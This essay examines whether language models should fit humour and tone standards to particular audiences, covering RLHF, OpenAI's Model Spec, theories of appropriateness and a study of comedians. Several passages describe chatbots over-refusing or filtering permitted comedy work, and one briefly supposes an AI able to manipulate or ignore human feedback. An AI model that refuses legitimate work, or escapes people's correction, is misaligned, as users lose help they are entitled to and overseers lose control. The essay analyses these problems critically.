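# Fitting language models' standards of humour and tone to their audiences instead of one global standard

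## How a model gets one default standard, and what the alternative is

A large language model generates text by predicting what comes next, and most people use one through a chatbot or another product, such as a writing tool. Its developer has to decide how it should talk to strangers. This gives the model a default standard, which is the content and tone it treats as acceptable when nobody has specified anything about its audience. The standard covers how rude a joke may be, which subjects it refuses to discuss, whether swearing is acceptable and how warm a reply sounds. The audience is the people who will read or hear the output, which may not include the person who typed the request.

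Some researchers and practitioners want to replace that default with standards fitted to particular audiences. One name for this idea is community-based alignment. Alignment generally means making a model behave as people intend, and community-based alignment means fitting it to the values and language norms of a specific community instead of an assumed global public. A norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group sustains by approving of it or disapproving of its opposite. Whether a remark or action is appropriate depends on whether a given group approves or disapproves of it in a given situation. Humour is a good test case because the effect of a joke depends so much on who tells it and who hears it.

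Take one request. A user says which ethnic group they belong to and asks for a joke about it. The same words arrive in four places:

- a comedy-writing app, where the user is a stand-up drafting a set for a club, and only part of the crowd will come from the group;
- a school tutor, where the user is thirteen and classmates can see the screen;
- a bank's help desk, where the user is waiting for news of a blocked card and the bank keeps the transcript;
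- a general chatbot, which receives the sentence and nothing else.

The same underlying model serves all four, and it cannot check whether the user belongs to the group. A joke that suits the club could be a bad one for the classroom.

### Where the default comes from

Developers first pretrain the model to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly scraped from the web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of the people who wrote that text don't know they contributed. At this stage the model has traces of many standards rather than a single one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the pretraining objective pushes a model to give each answer about as often as the writers in its data gave it. Asked for a joke about an ethnic group, the model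 might answer as a forum poster would or as a diversity trainer would.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the model to favour particular answers. The model produces two replies to a prompt and a rater picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies to predict which one a rater would pick. They then repeatedly adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all adopted this kind of training, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024).

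A model gets a single default standard because the usual reward model gives each joke one score, even if half the raters like it and half wince at it. Sorensen and colleagues describe this as fitting the "average" human preference and treating disagreement as noise. They also measured how the spread of models' answers changed with alignment training. They gave models multiple-choice opinion questions before and after the training, and compared the answers with those of people in the United States and Japan, using a distance scale where zero means identical distributions. For Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and from Japanese answers from 0.40 to 0.55. For GPT-3 the change was tiny, and the researchers could not confirm what training OpenAI had applied to the versions they tested. The study's result fits this explanation, but it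 describes older models and concerns survey opinions more than jokes.

Often nobody can tell whose average it is. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reviewed safety datasets and found that most give no geo-cultural information about their raters. They describe the rater pools as largely homogeneous geographically. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients, rather than the raters, often choose which values the labelling should favour.

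Developers also write documents describing the behaviour they want and train models to follow them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and generally prefer cultivated judgment to fixed rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on a ranking of instructions. Root and system rules rank highest, and no developer or user can override them. Defaults that a developer can change rank next, followed by defaults that a user can explicitly change, and then guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

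Some jokes fall under rules that a user can override, and others under rules that a user can't. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who calls himself a short, balding professor asks for a roast, and the approved reply mocks his height and hairline. His request overrides the rule against gratuitous abuse because that rule is only a user-level default. The rule against hateful content about race, religion and other protected characteristics is a root rule, and it covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans. It is therefore part of a shared floor, the minimum limits that hold for every audience whatever its norms, and it applies to the joke in the running example in all four settings. But audiences will disagree about whether an affectionate line about the user's own grandmother and her cooking demeans anyone, and the written rule doesn't specify whose reading of "demeans" should count.

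The last layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before whatever the user types. An operator, meaning the business or developer that builds a product on a model, can use one to say that this is a bank and that replies should be brief and formal. (OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls the operator's text a developer message.) A prompt can also shape an assistant's personality. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations for an early Anthropic assistant. Two of them had written the conversations ad hoc, so the assistant's personality came from two people's idea of a pleasant assistant. The models often steered away from harm, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

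In the IBM paper *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) complain that leading developers' methods produce one set of values for all contexts, all deployments and all time. That seems about right for the reward model, but it is too strong for the written rules, because OpenAI designed a whole layer of them to be overridden. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and treats tone as something users can steer without asking. The same post concedes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation. The default therefore matters most in a general chatbot, where there is nothing else to go on. It also matters where an operator has written a prompt about banking or algebra that doesn't mention humour.

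### What "harmless" leaves open

Much of this training is based on a 2021 definition by Askell and colleagues, which describes an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. Helpful means making a clear attempt at the task and asking for missing details. Honest means giving accurate information with the right degree of confidence. Harmless means refusing to aid dangerous acts, taking care with sensitive advice, and not being offensive or discriminatory. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) ranks the definition among the most influential frameworks of its kind, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page still gave it as the team's aim in late 2026.

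"Harmless" covers both danger and offence. Instructions for building a bomb are dangerous whoever reads them first, but whether a joke offends depends on who hears it, and the formula doesn't specify the audience. When a user writes stand-up, the crowd may laugh at a line that would humiliate the only pupil in a class who shares the user's background.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) says that what people consider harmful varies across people and cultures, and depends on the request, the user, the time and the place. It makes those who deploy a model responsible for how they define alignment. But training sets a standard before the model is deployed, because a rater comparing two jokes has to imagine some listener, and the listener they imagine affects the score.

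Better models may well learn to predict which jokes a given crowd will enjoy, which is a factual matter. But whether the crowd's enjoyment should outweigh the discomfort of one person in it is a question of values, and OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not settle such trade-offs. It says that what "helpful and safe" means is extremely dependent on context and results from value-laden decisions.

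Caution also has drawbacks. A model over-refuses when it declines a request that the relevant audience would find acceptable, for example by giving a stand-up comedian a polite lecture instead of help. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

### Four sizes of audience

Varshney and colleagues use a scale from communication theory to classify alignment efforts by whom they serve. *Dyadic* alignment involves one person and one AI system, which can adapt to each other. *Small-group* alignment involves a handful of people, perhaps with several AI agents. *Public* alignment serves a community. *Mass* alignment serves everyone, and would have to include the values of every individual and culture. The researchers know of no medium that could do this.

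The running example covers all four. The general chatbot has a mass standard because it has no other. The bank's customers are a public, as are a school's families. The pupils round the screen are a small group. The standard that matters for the stand-up's joke is that of the club audience, who never use the app, although the stand-up working alone with it looks dyadic.

A scale of sizes doesn't capture that last complication. Askell and colleagues distinguish operators and users, whose instructions Claude should act on, from third parties, whose interests still count. Ziems and colleagues discuss indirect stakeholders, such as patients whose doctors use a language model to take notes. For the joke, the indirect stakeholders include members of the ethnic group who see a clip of the set online. Spillovers, the effects of one group's standard on people outside that group, may be the hardest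 problem for any audience-fitting scheme.

Varshney and colleagues suggest that if the scope is narrow enough, few value conflicts will remain within it. That seems plausible for a comedy club. It works less well for their own example, a hypothetical counselling system that would be individualist in the United States and family-centred in China, because many people in each country want the opposite. Narrowing the scope also does nothing to resolve conflicts between scopes.

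### Three kinds of pluralism

A model can respond to human disagreement in more than one way. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three, and the labels have stuck.

Overton pluralism means giving the range of reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. For a query *x*, the target is the set *W(x)* of all answers that have suggestive evidence behind them or that significant parts of the population would accept. If asked for the joke, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot might offer a gentle version and a sharper one, and mention that some members of the group dislike both. That would be a reasonable reply to an unknown user, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a single line for a comedy set. Someone also still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

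Steerable pluralism means faithfully following the norms of a stated perspective or group when asked to. The model receives the query together with an attribute *a*, such as a community or a value, and its answer should be consistent with *a*. The comedy app could specify the norms of the club's regulars, and the tutor those of the school. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, stress that a changed answer is little evidence that the model has followed a group's norms faithfully, because a model can respond to the group's name with stereotypes. This is an obvious danger with ethnic humour. Sorensen and colleagues add that somebody must decide which attributes are off limits, such as hateful ones.

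Distributional pluralism means giving different answers as often as a stated population gives them. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

*P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)*

where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*, and the right side is the share of people in reference population *g* who give it. Suppose that half the user's ethnic group would tell a mild joke, three in ten a harsh one, and the rest none at all. A distributionally pluralistic model would do the same across many requests. That is valuable for simulating a survey. For the thirteen-year-old it means a three-in-ten chance of the harsh joke.

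The audience-aware proposal mostly needs steerable pluralism, applied to groups and subject to a shared minimum standard. Overton pluralism suits general chatbots, where the audience is unknown. Distributional data can show what a group thinks before anyone claims to follow its norms.

Any such claim also needs a reference group, the people whose judgments decide whether a fitted model has succeeded. Wu and Bodhwani use invented numbers to show how an average can hide large errors. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while a model gives 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The model matches humans perfectly overall, since both choose A half the time, but it is off by 0.6 for each group. If A is "this joke is fine", the model is too strict for the club and too permissive for the classroom.

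Smaller reference groups avoid that problem, but each estimate is then based on fewer respondents. The research has also concentrated on groups unlike a comedy club's regulars. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani surveyed, 29 met their stricter test of stating both a pluralistic aim and an empirical human reference. The references in those 29 were whole populations, countries or regions, and demographic subgroups.

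### Fitting a group is not personalising to a user

Many products already adapt to individual users through stored memories or custom instructions. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish this from representing a wider population. Accurately predicting what one user likes does not show that a system represents the population, and a system that matches the population may still misjudge any given member of it.

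Personalisation works well enough where the user is the whole audience, but the stand-up has to perform for a crowd on Thursday. After a month the app may have learned that the stand-up loves savage material about their own people, and a personalised model would supply more of it. The crowd has its own limits, and a model fitted to that crowd might offer a joke that the stand-up finds tame. The gap between the user's taste and the audience's standard is wider still with the pupil, since a school would hardly choose a thirteen-year-old's taste as its standard.

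### The five claims

The case for audience-fitted standards rests on five claims, and someone could accept the early ones and still reject the proposal.

1. **Standards of humour and tone vary by audience.** The variation has to lie between groups in particular. If people differ just as much within each group, group standards gain little over a global one.
2. **Applying one standard does harm.** Variation alone doesn't establish this. A bland default might cost the stand-up a few minutes of irritation, or it might shut some communities out of a useful tool.
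3. **Developers can fit models to groups.** Members of the group have to recognise the result as their own norms, and the shared floor has to survive the fitting.
4. **Fitting works in real products.** There the model may not know who is listening, users may lie about who they are, and a joke can travel well beyond the room it was for.
5. **Someone can legitimately choose the standards.** For the bank this is easy, since few people would dispute a bank's right to keep its help desk formal. For an ethnic group it is much harder. The group has no office that could sign off on a joke, its members disagree, and the user who says "I'm one of them" speaks for one person.

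## The theoretical case against a single standard

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) provides a theoretical basis for the first two claims, that standards vary by audience and that a single one does harm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom are at Google DeepMind, argue that people who disagree deeply about values manage to live together largely because they share judgments about what is appropriate. They apply the theory to chatbots, with comedy writing as a recurring example.

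### From precedent to norms

The theory starts with conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers answer the phone with "hello" because other people do, and another word would work just as well. A woodworking technique that people copy because it makes sturdier chairs is a skill, not a convention.

Leibo and colleagues turn this into a test by imagining an edit to someone's memory. In every phone call the person remembers, replace "hello" with "duck duck duck". If the person would now pick up the phone and say "duck duck duck", the greeting was a convention. In slightly simplified notation, let *o* be the situation, *a* the usual response, *a′* the substitute, *m* the person's memory and *m′* the edited memory. Then two things must hold:

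*p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)*

*p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′)*

After the edit, the old response is less likely than before and less likely than the new one. A fuller version applies the test in a particular context and adds that the new response becomes more likely as the edit covers more of the memories.

A sanction here means any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a smile, although in everyday English the word suggests punishment. A sanction doesn't have to reach its target. People who hear that a crowd booed a comic for a certain line learn something about the line, even if they weren't there. Convention determines which acts count as disapproval. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings that her displays of emotion were out of place, and her hosts had to make the warnings harsher. A comedy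 audience's reaction can also be misread, since a laugh can signal delight or embarrassment.

Finally, a norm depends on sanctions that are themselves a convention among strangers. The general disapproval of littering is a norm in this sense, but one family's rule about washing hands on coming home isn't. Among friends and relatives, appropriateness depends on their history together, and one person can change what is appropriate. In the running example, a club crowd consists largely of strangers, but the pupils round the screen know each other, so a general description of the school's norms would miss whatever happened between them last week.

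People can put explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, into agreed words. With implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation or how much to tip, they largely agree on individual cases but can't put the norm into agreed words. The US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart said of obscenity only that he knew it when he saw it. The two kinds of norm can conflict, as when the speed limit is 65 miles an hour but everyone on the road expects 75. Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow the implicit norm when nobody is watching. They also argue that short maxims contain too little information to settle hard cases, which they call the "poverty of proverbs".

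Comic taste seems mostly implicit. That may be why OpenAI's written rule against demeaning language doesn't settle whether the joke about the grandmother's cooking is acceptable. It also suggests that a developer would need to learn a club's standard from how the regulars react to actual jokes, because asking them for their rules would not capture it.

The theory behind this argument includes a bolder claim about psychology, that people choose what to do by asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation, much as a language model continues a text. The case against a single standard doesn't depend on whether this is a good model of the mind, as long as certain regularities in human behaviour hold.

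### Five regularities

Leibo and colleagues name five "stylised facts", broad patterns that a theory of appropriateness has to explain. A later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same five.

1. Appropriateness depends on context, which includes the situation, the identities and roles of the people involved, and their culture. Someone may joke about their own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily has crossed a line.
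2. It is arbitrary, in the sense that a group could have settled on something else. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. A word is a slur because people treat it as one, which makes using it no less serious.
3. Acting appropriately is usually automatic. People lower their voices indoors without thinking about it. They deliberate mainly in unfamiliar settings, such as another culture.
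4. It can change fast. In an experiment by Centola and colleagues (2018), once a minority with its own convention grew past about a quarter of the group, everyone else adopted it.
5. Approval and disapproval sustain it. People in a bar may tell off an acquaintance for an ethnic slur whether or not they belong to the group it targets.

The evidence for these claims comes from decades of research by others, very little of it about AI or jokes. Context dependence has the most support, and the argument relies on it most.

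Rapid change creates a problem for fitted standards as well as global ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. If *V* is what the user values and *M* is the assistant's picture of it, the picture updates as

*M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)*

and the assistant pulls the user's values towards that picture by *α(M − V)* at each step. With a small *λ* the picture goes stale, and with a large *α* the pull is strong. Strong alignment that never adjusted kept simulated people from adapting when their surroundings changed, a failure the researchers call value lock-in. This is a mathematical model of individuals, with no human data in it. But the worry carries over to groups. An app fitted to what a club laughed at three years ago could go on teaching its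 writers limits that the club has since dropped.

### The argument in steps

Leibo and colleagues never lay out their case as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed as one:

1. Whether a remark is acceptable depends on the situation and on the group judging it, so the words alone don't settle the matter.
2. Groups judge differently, so some remarks that one audience wants would offend another.
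3. A system with one standard for everybody answers to all of these audiences at once, and its owner has reason to worry most about those who take offence most easily.
4. Such a system will avoid whatever any sizeable audience might object to. What remains is a "lowest common denominator" model that tries to please too many audiences and pleases none.
5. Specialised systems escape this, because each answers mainly to its own users. This holds even if the same underlying model runs all of them.
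6. It would therefore be better to let communities of users set the standards for the systems they use, within limits set by developers and governments.

The first two steps are empirical, and ratings of actual jokes can test them. The third is about incentives. Leibo and colleagues point out that a social media platform polices what other people write, while a chatbot's developer publishes the chatbot's words more or less as its own. The developer therefore tends to adopt the kind of rules companies give staff who represent them in public. Leibo and colleagues also question whether the default reflects the average taste of raters, since raters can be applying the company's criteria rather than their own preferences. In that case, the default could be blander than most of the raters would have chosen. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*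 (2026) adds that companies that want scalable, consistent products tend to reward one coherent range of responses.

It is fairer to say that one standard serves some audiences well and others badly than to say that it "pleases none". Bland language suits the bank's help desk very well, and Leibo and colleagues themselves call corporate speech logical for a corporate representative. The weaker claim is enough to support the argument.

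A larger gap in the argument is that a single rulebook can include an instruction to adapt to the audience, as OpenAI's in effect does with its overridable defaults. The argument therefore counts against a standard that ignores its audience, but not against having one model or one set of rules about when to adapt. Leibo and colleagues would accept at least part of this, since they say explicitly that they don't object to a single general model. They want specialisation for appropriateness, not capability, so their argument still applies as models improve.

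### One model behind two icons

The main illustration is a phone with two apps, one with a blue icon labelled "Tech Support" and one with a red icon labelled "Comedy Writing Assistant". The same language model runs both and can do either job from either app.

Choosing an icon changes what the model can appropriately say, because the user has shown that they understand what kind of exchange they are starting. The model's abilities stay the same. People who open the comedy app for help with a router and get a wisecrack have little to complain about, since they could have opened the blue app. They could fairly complain if the blue app made the same wisecrack.

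The click gives the model information and works as a kind of consent, but both have limits when there is an audience beyond the user. The stand-up who taps the red icon has told the app that this is comedy and has agreed to see some rough material, but the app still doesn't know who will be at the show. The stand-up also can't consent on behalf of the audience, or of members of the ethnic group who come across a clip. The person tapping the icon could also be thirteen. People who use one app may also be outraged that another app with different standards exists at all, as Leibo and colleagues notice.

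A general chatbot has only one icon, so the user's own words have to serve the same purpose as separate icons. A request like "Help me write a set for a club" does most of what the red icon does. This weakens the case for separate apps, at least for users who think to explain themselves.

### What the chatbot doesn't know

People who type to a chatbot know who they are, who made the chatbot and why they came. The chatbot has no equivalent information about them, or about whether it is addressing one person or a crowd. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a chatbot in this position can succeed only by keeping its language as bland as possible, and that this is why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines.

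Ignorance alone wouldn't produce that result, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a sharp joke is worth 1 point in front of a club and costs 20 in front of a classroom, while a bland one is worth nothing anywhere. If *p* is the chance that the listeners are a classroom, the expected value of the sharp joke is

*(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p*

This is positive only when *p* is below about 5%, so a chatbot that is 94% sure it's writing for a club should still play it safe. If the harm from a mistake is 2 instead of 20, the threshold rises to one in three. Blandness therefore comes from both uncertainty about the audience and a judgment about how bad the worst case is. Someone who thinks developers exaggerate the harm of a misplaced joke can accept the argument about missing context and still want a bolder default.

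Some of the same researchers returned to this in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome …* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), which compares society to a patchwork quilt of communities and describes AI failures as behaviour that breaks the rules of a particular patch. In the version they posted on the forum LessWrong, they say that designers who can't tell a quiet library from a lively casino have to choose a default that suits the least forgiving setting. They call this as much a problem of data as of intelligence.

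Leibo and colleagues think that putting the missing facts in the prompt would usually be enough, without retraining the model. They would start with facts that are public or easy to establish, such as the kind of app, the day's news and the holidays. The user's age, gender, race and location are sensitive, but would often help more. For example, software and human moderators both flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts, and knowing a writer's likely background might reduce this error. In the running example, the most important fact is whether the user belongs to the ethnic group, which is also sensitive.

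Assistants now know more about their users than they did in 2024. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that use memory and past conversations to keep refining their picture of a user. That partly closes the gap in what assistants know about their audience, though not for the stand-up comedian, whose audience the assistant never interacts with.

### Could a thin morality be enough?

Someone who accepts all of this might still argue that a single standard could work if it contained only what every culture already shares. The terms used in this debate come from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994). A thick morality is a community's full sense of right and wrong, including its own ideas about honour, duty and piety. A thin morality consists of a few abstract demands that outsiders recognise too. Walzer begins with marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading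 "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once what they meant, but agreeing on those words would not have told anyone how to design a health system.

Leibo and colleagues take from Walzer the idea that people grow up inside a thick morality rather than starting with a thin, shared one and adding local detail. Breaking a purely local rule feels just as wrong to people as breaking a shared one. If that is right, nobody can tell by introspection which rules are shared, including the people who write rules at AI companies.

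In 1983 the psychologist Elliot Turiel defended an opposing view, that concern about harm and equality is a universal part of moral development. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues left this question open and said it was enough for their argument that a large part of appropriateness is arbitrary. In the 2025 quilt paper, they treated Turiel's view as already refuted by cross-cultural data. The earlier position is safer and is sufficient for their argument.

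A thin morality, even if one exists, helps with humour only if it can settle particular cases. "Don't demean people" may well be acceptable everywhere, and it rules out the crudest ethnic jokes, but it doesn't settle whether to allow a joke about a grandmother's cooking. The essay *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* makes the same criticism of honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. Safety may be no firmer a standard, since *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper on overcautious health answers, says it "looks different in different places to different people".

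Thin rules are still useful, and the quilt paper relies on them. Leibo and colleagues want the provider of a base model to keep "fundamental safety guardrails" in place whatever communities build on top of it. They also defend condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, but as a practical rule that protects pluralism rather than as a timeless truth. A developer would build in the same minimum rules under either justification.

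### Why jokes are harder than manners

A joke usually has to break a norm, whereas a help desk can be polite without breaking any. This is the central idea of benign violation theory, which the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren set out in *Benign Violations* (2010). They argue that people find something funny when it seems to violate some sense of how things ought to be, it also seems harmless or acceptable, and they see both at once. A remark can therefore fail by being dull, if it violates nothing, or by offending people, if the violation doesn't seem benign.

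A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the listener doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or because it feels distant. All three depend on the listener. In one of McGraw and Warren's experiments, people read about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV to attract members. Churchgoers, who cared more about the norm this broke, were less likely to find it funny than people who didn't go to church.

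The theory gives a more precise reason why one standard fits badly. To simplify, each audience has a range of severity within which jokes work. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the range is 1 to 3 for a classroom, 2 to 4 for an office and 5 to 8 for a club. A joke at 2.5 works in the classroom and the office but fails in the club, and no joke works in all three. Adding an audience can narrow the range they share but never widen it. Real jokes don't fall on one scale, because an audience may be relaxed about sex but sensitive about religion, and this makes the overlap harder to find.

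A model with a global standard can still be funny. A pun breaks only a rule of language, and hardly anyone is strongly attached to such rules, so puns are acceptable to almost any audience. But a single standard pushes a model towards this kind of safe material, and professional comedians have complained about something similar. The theory's terms "violation" and "benign" are also loose enough to fit nearly any joke after the fact, so the theory explains why audiences differ much better than it predicts which joke a given audience will like.

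### Offensive speech as resistance

How an audience receives a remark depends on who makes it and at whose expense, as well as on its severity. In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) argue that offensiveness lies in a relation between people, and that evaluations of offensive speech should consider its effects as well as its literal meaning. They draw their examples from the queer community. They call their approach the cynic perspective, after the ancient Greek Cynics, who flouted decorum to challenge convention.

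Reclaimed slurs are the clearest example. Members of a targeted group may use a slur among themselves with affection or defiance, while the same word from an outsider is an insult. Software that analyses only the words can't distinguish the two uses. Leibo and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva and colleagues, which found that drag queens' posts often got high toxicity scores for language their own community took as playful. Leibo and colleagues also cite researchers, including Díaz and colleagues, who argue that such heavy-handed filtering can further marginalize minority voices.

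The same reasoning supports the distinction comics draw between punching up and punching down. A minority comic's joke mocking the powerful may have the same structure as a powerful person's joke mocking the minority. But the second adds to the contempt that the minority already faces, while the first may give them some relief from it. A flat ban on ethnic jokes falls hardest on people who use such jokes to talk about their own lives, even though it looks neutral.

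This is a good argument against filtering by vocabulary, but it is harder to turn into instructions for a model. The instructions would depend on whether the user belongs to the group, and on who holds power, which varies because a group that is weak in one country may be dominant in another. It is also unclear who the speaker is. A stand-up who performs a line containing a reclaimed slur is a member of the group, but a chatbot that produces the same line in its own voice is a company's product and belongs to no such group. A drafting tool for performers can avoid this last problem more easily than a companion that tells jokes itself.

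### Appropriate is not the same as right

Díaz and colleagues also expose a limit of the theory of appropriateness. The speakers they discuss break prevailing norms on purpose because they think those norms are unjust. The theory defines norms by patterns of approval, so under it these speakers are simply violators. Siding with them requires a further judgment that the norm deserves to be broken.

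Leibo and colleagues concede that there is "no neat mapping" between what is appropriate and what is morally good. People once considered slavery appropriate. In today's offices, women do a disproportionate share of necessary but unrewarding tasks, which they volunteer for and are asked to do more often. A community's approval therefore can't by itself settle whether a model should say something. For example, a model could faithfully follow the norms of a club where everyone enjoys contempt for an absent minority.

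Leibo and colleagues cite the journalist Max Fisher's account of a man accused of violence whose radicalisation took six months and "began as a joke". He and a friend had been trading racist memes to shock each other, and over time he came to mean them. The friend, they observe, could as easily have been a companion chatbot. If the chatbot lets the jokes pass, the user may learn that they are tolerated, and if it answers in kind, he may learn that they are normal. They suggest that companions should represent the norms of wider society as well as the user's preferences, and should sometimes rebuke the user lightly.

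That seems sensible, but it is an exception to fitting, because the wider society's standard overrides the one the user has chosen. The theory has no rule for when this should happen. A position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), endorses the pluralist critique of training towards a single target, and its title names our aspirations as another possible goal. But communities differ in their aspirations as well as in their habits, so they would still disagree about what standard a model should follow.

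A commenter on the LessWrong version of the quilt essay made the objection more bluntly, writing that some practices are "moral atrocities full stop" and that the right response to a community that treasures them is to push back rather than compromise. In the essay, Leibo and colleagues anticipate the charge of relativism. They reply that norms vary but the means of living together, such as courts and negotiation, can be studied and built rigorously, and they call this pragmatism. This reply helps where institutions work and people trust them, but it helps less where the institutions themselves support the atrocity, as courts and legislatures did with slavery.

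### Does the theory miss the larger dangers?

The quilt essay also attacks much of AI alignment research, and this criticism drew the most resistance. Leibo and colleagues think the field rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the belief that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree on a single ethics. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for advanced AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Leibo and colleagues reject the axiom and would treat disagreement as permanent.

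Several readers thought the essay misdescribed its opponents. One commenter replied that values can differ freely between people, and that Yudkowsky's proposal is to act where human values already cohere, without imposing agreement. Leibo and colleagues answered that in practice somebody has to decide where values cohere, and will do so from inside one culture, so the result will look just like an imposition to people elsewhere. This is their best reply, and it applies equally to a company deciding which jokes are inoffensive. Other commenters noted that much of the field has a more modest aim than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky has written that he is asking only for an AI that leaves a real chance of survivors, not one that matches human values exactly.

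Another commenter expected superhuman, fully autonomous AI before 2028 and said that talk of making chatbots polite was "missing the point rather badly". Leibo and colleagues answered that rudeness is only today's form of inappropriate behaviour, and that the possible harm will grow as people give AI systems more authority to make decisions. The commenter replied that they mostly agreed with the theory and had objected to its picture of the future.

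How much this objection matters depends on what the theory is for. Its explanation of why one sense of humour won't suit every audience is no weaker if other AI risks are far more serious. The theory is much weaker as a replacement for alignment, because norms work through approval and disapproval, which restrain only those who respond to them. Leibo and colleagues raise the case of an AI powerful enough to manipulate or ignore such feedback. They answer that people should design decentralised feedback mechanisms that get stronger when something tries to manipulate them, but they don't explain how to build one.

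## What professional comedians reported

Comedians should be among the first to notice if a single standard pushes chatbots towards safe material. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) asked twenty comedians about this in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, the study that proposed community-based alignment in comedy. All four researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and two of them had performed comedy with AI since 2016.

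### Forty-five minutes with a chatbot

The twenty comedians all performed live and already used AI in their work. Ten took part in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten joined smaller online workshops later that year. Each comedian received £300 for a three-hour session.

The comedians spent about 45 minutes alone with a chatbot, trying to produce material they would be comfortable presenting. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT-3.5. The online groups used their own accounts with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Between them they worked in seven languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Swedish. The comedians then filled in questionnaires and talked for an hour in a focus group.

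One questionnaire measured the Creativity Support Index, a score out of 100 for how well a tool supports creative work, where 90 is excellent and 50 is mediocre. It covers exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration and whether the results repay the effort. Each person rates two statements about each of these six aspects from 1 to 10. They also see the aspects in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and pick the one in each pair that matters more to them when writing comedy. If *c* is the number of times they picked an aspect, and *r* and *s* are its two ratings, then

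*CSI = ⅓ × the sum of c(r + s) over the six aspects*

A tool is therefore penalised little for being poor at something the person doesn't care about. This helps here because the collaboration statements are about working with other people, which hardly applied to a comedian alone with a chatbot.

The mean score was 54.6, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the comedians disagreed a good deal. The August group averaged 50 and the December group 60, a difference Mirowski and colleagues did not consider significant. With ten people in each group and standard deviations of 15.8 and 19.6, the standard error of that difference is about eight points. The study was too small to detect a moderate improvement, and the December group, unlike the August group, worked online and chose its own model.

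Most of the comedians enjoyed the session, but most weren't proud of what they wrote and didn't think it was unique. Full-time stand-ups gave lower scores than improvisers, actors and dancers did. People who wrote in languages other than English gave higher scores, which is surprising given what some of them said afterwards.

### Bland drafts and early edits

The comedians used the chatbots to brainstorm, translate, criticise drafts and produce a rough structure for a sketch, but they usually had to supply the punchlines. One said the only funny thing in the output was the joke they had put in the prompt. Six called the output "bland" or "generic", and one likened it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

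The theory of a lowest common denominator predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that chatbots in 2023 were bad at writing jokes. A chatbot with the right standard for a comedy club would still be dull if it wrote badly, and the focus groups could not show whether the standard or the writing was the cause.

The complaints about filtering have more to do with the standard itself. Comedians already edit their own work for offence, but late in the process. One participant described writing as a series of stages in which the writer notices that something is offensive or marginalises people and then makes it more acceptable. The chatbot started doing this "before you have a chance to explore". Another pointed out that writers who don't like what an AI produces can choose not to use it. On this view, the filter mostly removes drafts that nobody would have performed, along with whatever those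 drafts might have led to.

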